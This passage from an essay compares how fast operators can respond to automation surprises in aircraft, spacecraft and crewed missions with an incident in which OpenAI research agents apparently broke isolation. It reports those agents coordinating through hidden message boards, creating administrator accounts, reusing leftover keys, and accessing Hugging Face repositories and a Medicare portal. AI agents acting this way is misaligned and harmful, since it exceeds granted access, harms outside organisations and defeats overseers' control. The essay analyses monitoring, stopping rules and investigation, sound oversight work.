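The METR investigators had incomplete records, a familiar problem with telemetry. Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased recent parts of some transcripts, and others appeared to break off early. The team estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Unlike spacecraft event records, the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

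The choice of records also affected what the investigators could see. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a larger set only on their third visit: 1,196 transcripts, selected using a simpler criterion, whether the agent had used the main message board. This set let them trace almost any message to its sender, and they revised their report substantially.

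Air-crash investigators have much more control over the evidence than the METR team had. OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and asked for access like the NTSB's and editorial independence. The METR team says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

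Their task was narrower than a full accident investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which it expects to take weeks or months. OpenAI's own report describes agents that were rewarded after getting around the limits of their tasks, and finds that this kind of probing became more common over part of the research model's training. Outside investigators have not checked that finding.

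### The Medicare portal

The delay was longer in another case. According to the reported dates, an agent at OpenAI accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

The notice came exactly twelve weeks after the access, and none of that delay was signal travel time. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the access, and another ten days to nearly six weeks passed before the notice, depending on when in August OpenAI found out.

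The response-time formula holds only if whoever learns of the action can also respond to it. When an agent enters someone else's system, its supervisor can stop the agent, but only the system's owner can check the damage, change passwords or warn the people affected. The owner's response time includes the wait for the supervisor to report the intrusion, unless the owner spots it first. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion into its systems and shut the agents out a week before OpenAI knew they were involved. An organisation that monitors its systems less closely may have to rely entirely on the supervisor to notice an intrusion and be willing to report it.

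### Shortening the delay

Unlike the signal delay to Pluto, the delay in reading an organisation's logs can be shortened. The obvious way is to have software check them as the agents work. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a second model examines risky tool calls before the agent can carry them out. The system was not running during the July tests. OpenAI later applied it to logs from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log tested.

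That result is encouraging, but the test favoured the reviewer because OpenAI already knew that these logs contained an attack. A useful test would also count false alarms over thousands of ordinary runs, since staff who receive too many warnings will stop reading them carefully. At He and colleagues' company, human reviewers coped with a heavier load by approving more changes without comment, and people who approve an agent's tool calls could do the same.

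A simple stopping rule would depend less on people's attention. OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone, so software could have paused the tests as soon as one agent's message reached another, and left people to investigate afterwards. Pausing an evaluation takes some time and money but rarely does any harm, whereas New Horizons could not pause its flyby.

### What stopping an agent leaves behind

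Pausing early matters because stopping an agent does not undo what it has done to other systems. By the time OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, they had downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and copied some private data to public pages. Wolf has said no critical information was stolen, but ending the runs could not retrieve any copies others had made.

On 20 July, responders cleaning up OpenAI's own systems removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected computing cluster from scratch. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family four days later.

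Things that agents leave behind can also affect other agents. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared service, which erased the first message board, but agents trained while the earlier boards were in use built a new one within two days. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that the attackers had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. Most of the attack's coordinators had stopped running a week earlier.

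## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI had more time to stop its agents than Mars Global Surveyor's operators had to save their spacecraft, and far more than the Asiana crew had to save their aircraft. The table compares the cases by response time and time to harm. Unless otherwise noted, both times are measured from the onboard action that led to the surprise. For the Hugging Face attack, they are measured from when the agents set up their new message board on 8 July.

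| Case | Who or what held the wrong belief | First sign | Response time | Time to harm | Evidence available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana Flight 214 | The pilots, who thought the autothrottle would hold their speed | A mode label changing to HOLD | About 73 seconds | About 80 seconds | Live displays; two recorders afterwards | Crash, three deaths |
| Deep Space 1 deadlock | The developers, who expected the engine to shut down on time | A missing command | Over 9 hours from noticing | No fixed limit, as a back-up command stopped the engine | Event records; answers to queries | No damage |
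| Mars Global Surveyor | The operators, about a memory address; later the onboard software, about an array and a battery | Alarms five months after the upload | No command had any known effect | Five months from the upload; 10 to 12 hours from the last contact | 13 minutes of telemetry; the command history | Spacecraft lost |
| New Horizons | The ground team, who did not know that two jobs would clash | Loss of signal | 22 hours 36 minutes | 70 hours 31 minutes, when the flyby sequence was due | Telemetry up to the switch; the backup computer's signal | Flyby succeeded, 30 of 496 observations lost |
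| Perseverance's heated activities | The operators, who expected an activity to fit its window | The activity missing from the telemetry | The next sol at the earliest | Less than a sol | The planner's schedules; the as-run plan | Activity dropped |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI staff, who thought the agents were isolated | An alert on 27 June about an earlier message board | Over 11 days | Nearly 54 hours | About 1,300 transcripts; Hugging Face's server records | Private data copied |

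The Triton rehearsal is missing because its spacecraft was imaginary and nothing could come to harm.

The operators of Deep Space 1 and New Horizons could respond before harm occurred, which is the condition for intervention. Mars Global Surveyor's operators also had enough time, but they had not diagnosed the problem. Perseverance's operators routinely learn that the rover has dropped an activity too late to prevent it, but they lose only that activity and can schedule it again.

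Asiana Flight 214 seems to meet the condition too, since 73 is less than 80. The aircraft still crashed, because engines at idle take several seconds to produce thrust and a sinking aircraft takes longer to start climbing. The condition therefore needs another term, *C*, for the time a correction takes to work once it arrives.

*R* + *C* < *H*

At San Francisco only seven seconds remained for *C*. On New Horizons, *C* was the longest part of the recovery. The first recovery command arrived within 23 hours, but the rest took about 46 more. Sources give two dates for the last step, and if the later one is right, the team finished about two hours before the deadline.

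Signal delay does not separate the successes from the failures in these six cases. The crew of Flight 214 and the supervisors of the AI agents had no delay, while the New Horizons team waited nearly nine hours for every reply. Cases that someone chose to document cannot show how much delay matters in general. But in both successful recoveries, the system had settled into a state in which it could wait, and the people on the ground understood that state well enough to choose a sensible next step. Mars Global Surveyor's safe mode drained its batteries, and the AI agents had no safe mode.

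### Cockpit remedies at a distance

Most cockpit remedies help a person notice or understand the current mode. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a survey of research on accidents, lists better feedback, better mental models and forcing functions among the countermeasures to mode error. Forcing functions block an action until the operator has met some condition. Under signal delay, each remedy has a partial substitute.

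A clearer mode display shows a change where the pilot is already looking. The nearest equivalent for a distant spacecraft is the event record. Unlike a label on a screen, it can still be read an hour later by an engineer who looked away. But it describes the mode at the time of sending, and it depends on a radio link that the mode change may interrupt, as happened on New Horizons. A display on the ground should show how old each value is. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay*, by Rader, Reagan and colleagues, summarises a NASA meeting on delayed communication at which the astronaut Stan Love advised speakers never to use phrases like "two minutes ago", because nobody can tell what they refer to. He recommended an absolute clock.

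Spoken callouts let a second person check an action against what they expected. A spacecraft can send a record of its action, but any objection will arrive after the action is over. Comparing telemetry with a prediction therefore reveals a mismatch too late for anyone to prevent it. To have a chance of preventing one, a second engineer has to challenge the command before the ground transmits it. Supervisors of AI agents have an easier option, since software can hold a risky tool call until a reviewer approves it.

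Crews in delay experiments have kept spoken calls but changed their form. Love suggested that a speaker announce the recipient and topic ten seconds ahead, so that the crew member can stop and listen, and that the person replying name the message they are answering. He found delayed voice communication hard even with these aids.

Training gives pilots a mental model that they can use within seconds. A ground team can work out the answer by running a testbed, so delay matters little here, and the team may do better than a pilot working from memory. But the team isn't working with the real machine. Deep Space 1's testbed had a different asteroid file and probably different timing between threads. Mars Global Surveyor's operators ran their fatal memory load on a testbed, but they checked only that the values reached the specified addresses, which were wrong, and not how the spacecraft would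 behave afterwards.

Someone therefore still needs a good enough model to know what to test. Rader and colleagues draw on two procedures that astronauts on the International Space Station carried out without help from the ground. They report that instructions should explain why each step is there, because a crew that knows the reason can respond better when something unexpected happens. Event records could help engineers in the same way by naming the rule behind an action. That would have helped Perseverance's operators, who could not see the workarounds in their planner.

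Operators often apply one remedy themselves by using fewer modes. Woods and colleagues describe a computerised patient monitor that physicians used only in part during its first three months in heart surgery. They also cite several studies in which people switched to simpler modes when their workload became too high. A pilot can do this during a flight, but a space mission has to set its limits in advance, as Perseverance's team does with its start-time windows. Such limits reduce flexibility and can fail undetected, as those on Mars Global Surveyor's solar arrays did.

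Disconnecting the automation in a cockpit stops the software and puts a person in control. Safe mode doesn't put a person in control, and it stops the software only partly, because other software still points the spacecraft and manages its power. If that software is wrong about the spacecraft's condition, nobody is there to fly by hand. New Horizons's planners avoided safe mode during the busiest part of the flyby, when stopping would have done more harm than most faults. Ending an AI agent's run is closer to a real disconnection, but any accounts and keys the agent created keep working.

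Ground controllers may also hesitate to intervene without current information. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) expect that mission control would not risk sending commands "in the blind" to a crewed ship bound for Mars. Mars Global Surveyor's operators sent hundreds of such commands, but by then they risked little by doing so.

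### Forecasting the mode on arrival

For a distant controller, mode awareness means forecasting the mode the spacecraft will be in when the next command arrives.

Suppose an instrument on a Mars orbiter has one slot for running command sequences, and light takes 20 minutes each way. Telemetry sent at 12:00 shows the slot empty and reaches Earth at 12:20. At 12:30 an operator sends the instrument a harmless command, which arrives at 12:50. But at 12:45, a sequence that the team stored days earlier starts raising the instrument's voltage in the same slot. The command and the sequence collide, which usually puts the spacecraft into safe mode. The operator read the telemetry correctly, and the command would have been safe at 12:00, when the slot was empty.

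The operator could have avoided this by looking up the stored sequences and waiting for the slot to clear. More generally, to predict the spacecraft's state, the team has to start from the last confirmed state, apply everything due to run since then, and add any commands already on their way. If the spacecraft follows a fixed list and nothing goes wrong, this gives a single predicted state.

The team must then allow for automatic responses that may have fired since the spacecraft sent the telemetry. If three responses may each have fired or not, the spacecraft could be in any of eight states. An onboard planner such as Perseverance's adds more possibilities, because it chooses when each activity starts.

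A command is safe if it does no harm in any state the spacecraft could be in. Otherwise, it can include a check, such as an instruction to run only if the slot is empty. The check reads the mode on the spacecraft, where the information is current, so signal delay doesn't affect that part of the decision. It still depends on the onboard reading being correct, and several were wrong on Mars Global Surveyor. If the check stops a command from running, the spacecraft also needs to report that, or the team will be surprised again.

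The same difficulty arises with human crews. Rader and colleagues list among their main lessons that the crew's and mission control's understanding of a situation can diverge quickly when events move fast. Love suggests including the forecast in the message. For example, the ground tells the crew that it will be time to stop the water flow when they receive the call, so the speaker has already allowed for the delay.

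Unlike operators of distant spacecraft, supervisors of AI agents can pause the agent, read its present state and then decide what to do, so they can usually avoid forecasting.

### Judging a surprise when the ending is known

By the time people ask why nobody saw a surprise coming, they know how it ended. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement.

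In his first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence saying which outcome had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them.

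English-speaking students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all of them, people who had read the reported outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The relative increase was generally larger for less likely outcomes, which matters for accidents because they usually seem unlikely beforehand.

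Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, Hebrew-speaking students rated it 5.8 if they had read that the British won, 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkas won and 4.3 if they did not know. The sentence seemed more relevant to students who had read the ending it helped to explain.

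Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They overestimated what they would have known, and in a third experiment students overestimated what other people had known. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures. Other studies also support the general finding, though. Woods and colleagues describe one in which anaesthesiologists judged identical care more harshly when the patient had done badly. They add that several researchers have found hindsight bias among medical practitioners rating how likely a diagnosis had been.

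A reviewer who knows that Flight 214 ran out of speed will see the HOLD label as an obvious warning, but in the cockpit it was one signal among many. Signal delay makes this hindsight problem worse because operators also look back on events that have already happened. A pilot sees events as they unfold, while a supervisor who opens a log in the morning may read the outcome first. Mars Global Surveyor's engineers already knew that their spacecraft had gone silent when they considered its old array damage, which may have made the damage look more relevant than it was.

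Woods and colleagues report that warning people about hindsight bias or telling them to ignore the outcome does little. It helps more to have reviewers explain how other outcomes could have happened. For investigations, Woods and colleagues recommend a "neutral observer" test, in which people with similar expertise who do not know the outcome judge the situation from the information available at each point.

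Before judging what the operators of a distant system did, an investigator has to rebuild what they knew at each moment. That requires knowing when each event happened, when its record reached the ground and when somebody read it. The Deep Space Network recorded Mars Global Surveyor's faint signal within hours of the first alarms, but the team found the recording only days later. A reviewer who used the recording date would blame the operators for ignoring something they had not yet seen. AI agents' logs suit this method because an investigator can cut one off at any line and give the earlier part to someone who hasn't read the rest.

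The method does not excuse everyone. A neutral observer shown only what OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June might well have stopped the run.

A safe landing can also hide mistakes. Woods and colleagues describe a 1991 flight whose crew faced 54 warning messages, suspected an engine that was working normally and landed safely. They learned that the aircraft was on fire only when air traffic control told them on the runway. An investigator who looked only at the outcome would miss both the wrong diagnosis and the warning system that contributed to it.

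### Whether delay helps

Some people also see an advantage in working at a distance. The JPL engineers at the NASA meeting pointed out that a robotic spacecraft can usually pause after a fault, which gives its operators the "luxury" of a long diagnosis. Sarter and Woods observe in their report on automation that pilots tend to be short of time just when they need to think. Distant operators can often think after the busiest moment has passed. They can bring in colleagues, try a fix on a testbed and keep several explanations open, as the Deep Space 1 and New Horizons teams did.

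Most of these benefits come from having a long time before harm occurs, and signal delay uses up some of that time. Had New Horizons been as close as the Moon, its team could have spent the same 14 hours on the ground before sending the first recovery command and had nearly nine more hours for the rest of the recovery. A team can choose to wait even without a delay, but a delay makes waiting compulsory, which could help people who tend to react too quickly. A rule requiring a second opinion would provide much of the same protection, and the team could waive it in an emergency.

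Extra time also helps little unless operators have both the right evidence and a sound mental model of the system. Mars Global Surveyor's operators lacked the evidence, and many of the pilots Mauro and colleagues questioned lacked a sound model.

### Crews who depend on the ground

Crewed spaceflight lies between the cockpit and the robotic mission, because astronauts can act at once but depend on experts on Earth. Even short delays matter. On Apollo 16, signals took a little over a second each way. Mission control noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and had his colleague secure them before they snagged. But when controllers saw on camera that John Young was about to tear out the cable of a heat-flow experiment, they had no time to stop him. Young had raised the problem before the flight, and nobody had acted on it.

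Parisi and colleagues worked through such events on paper, assuming longer delays. They argue that the 5 to 14 second round-trip delays expected on new lunar missions could make warnings like the one about the straps arrive too late. They also worry about rapid exchanges such as those on Apollo 13, when the ground thought that a fuel cell had 18 minutes left and the normal procedure for transferring navigation data took about 20. Controllers shortened the procedure while they talked the crew through it, and a longer delay would have slowed each question and confirmation.

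They also imagined a 2013 cooling failure on the International Space Station happening instead on a ship bound for Mars, with a signal delay of 20 minutes each way. Four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms, restart the pump and decide what to switch off, which ground teams largely did for the station. Mission control would still help with planning and analysis. The real repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work. These are reasoned projections, and Parisi and colleagues call their estimates for delays over three seconds "notional".

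Experiments have found both small and large effects of signal delay. In one, a crew lived for 14 days in an undersea habitat off Florida, spending half the mission with no delay and half with a delay of 20 minutes each way and only two contacts a day. Across more than 340 exploration tasks, Rader and colleagues report little detectable difference between the two halves in how many tasks the crew completed or how long they took. On a later mission in the same habitat, communication between crew and ground broke down badly during two simulated emergencies, one with a 5-minute delay and the other with a 10-minute delay.

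These results are compatible. The crew could do its planned tasks without waiting for an answer, so the delay rarely added to its response time. In an emergency the crew needed help from the ground before harm occurred, and a delay of 10 minutes each way used up much of the time available. There were very few emergencies, however, and no one was in real danger.

Tools can reduce some of the effects of delay. In another NASA experiment, four crews worked through two-hour simulations with equipment failures and medical problems. As the delay increased, their workload rose and coordinating with the ground became harder. Text messages, electronic procedures and better warning software reduced both problems, although the researchers expected serious failures on a real spacecraft to be harder to handle.

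The evidence is thinnest for the shortest and longest delays. In *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reviewed 32 results from 22 papers and found only one with a delay in the range expected at the Moon. In that study, air traffic controllers talked to the pilots of simulated drones. Four papers examined problem-solving with a delay of five minutes each way, but none examined it at the Mars maximum of 22 minutes. The team planned laboratory studies with delays of up to ten seconds, in which one participant would act as an astronaut and the other as mission control.
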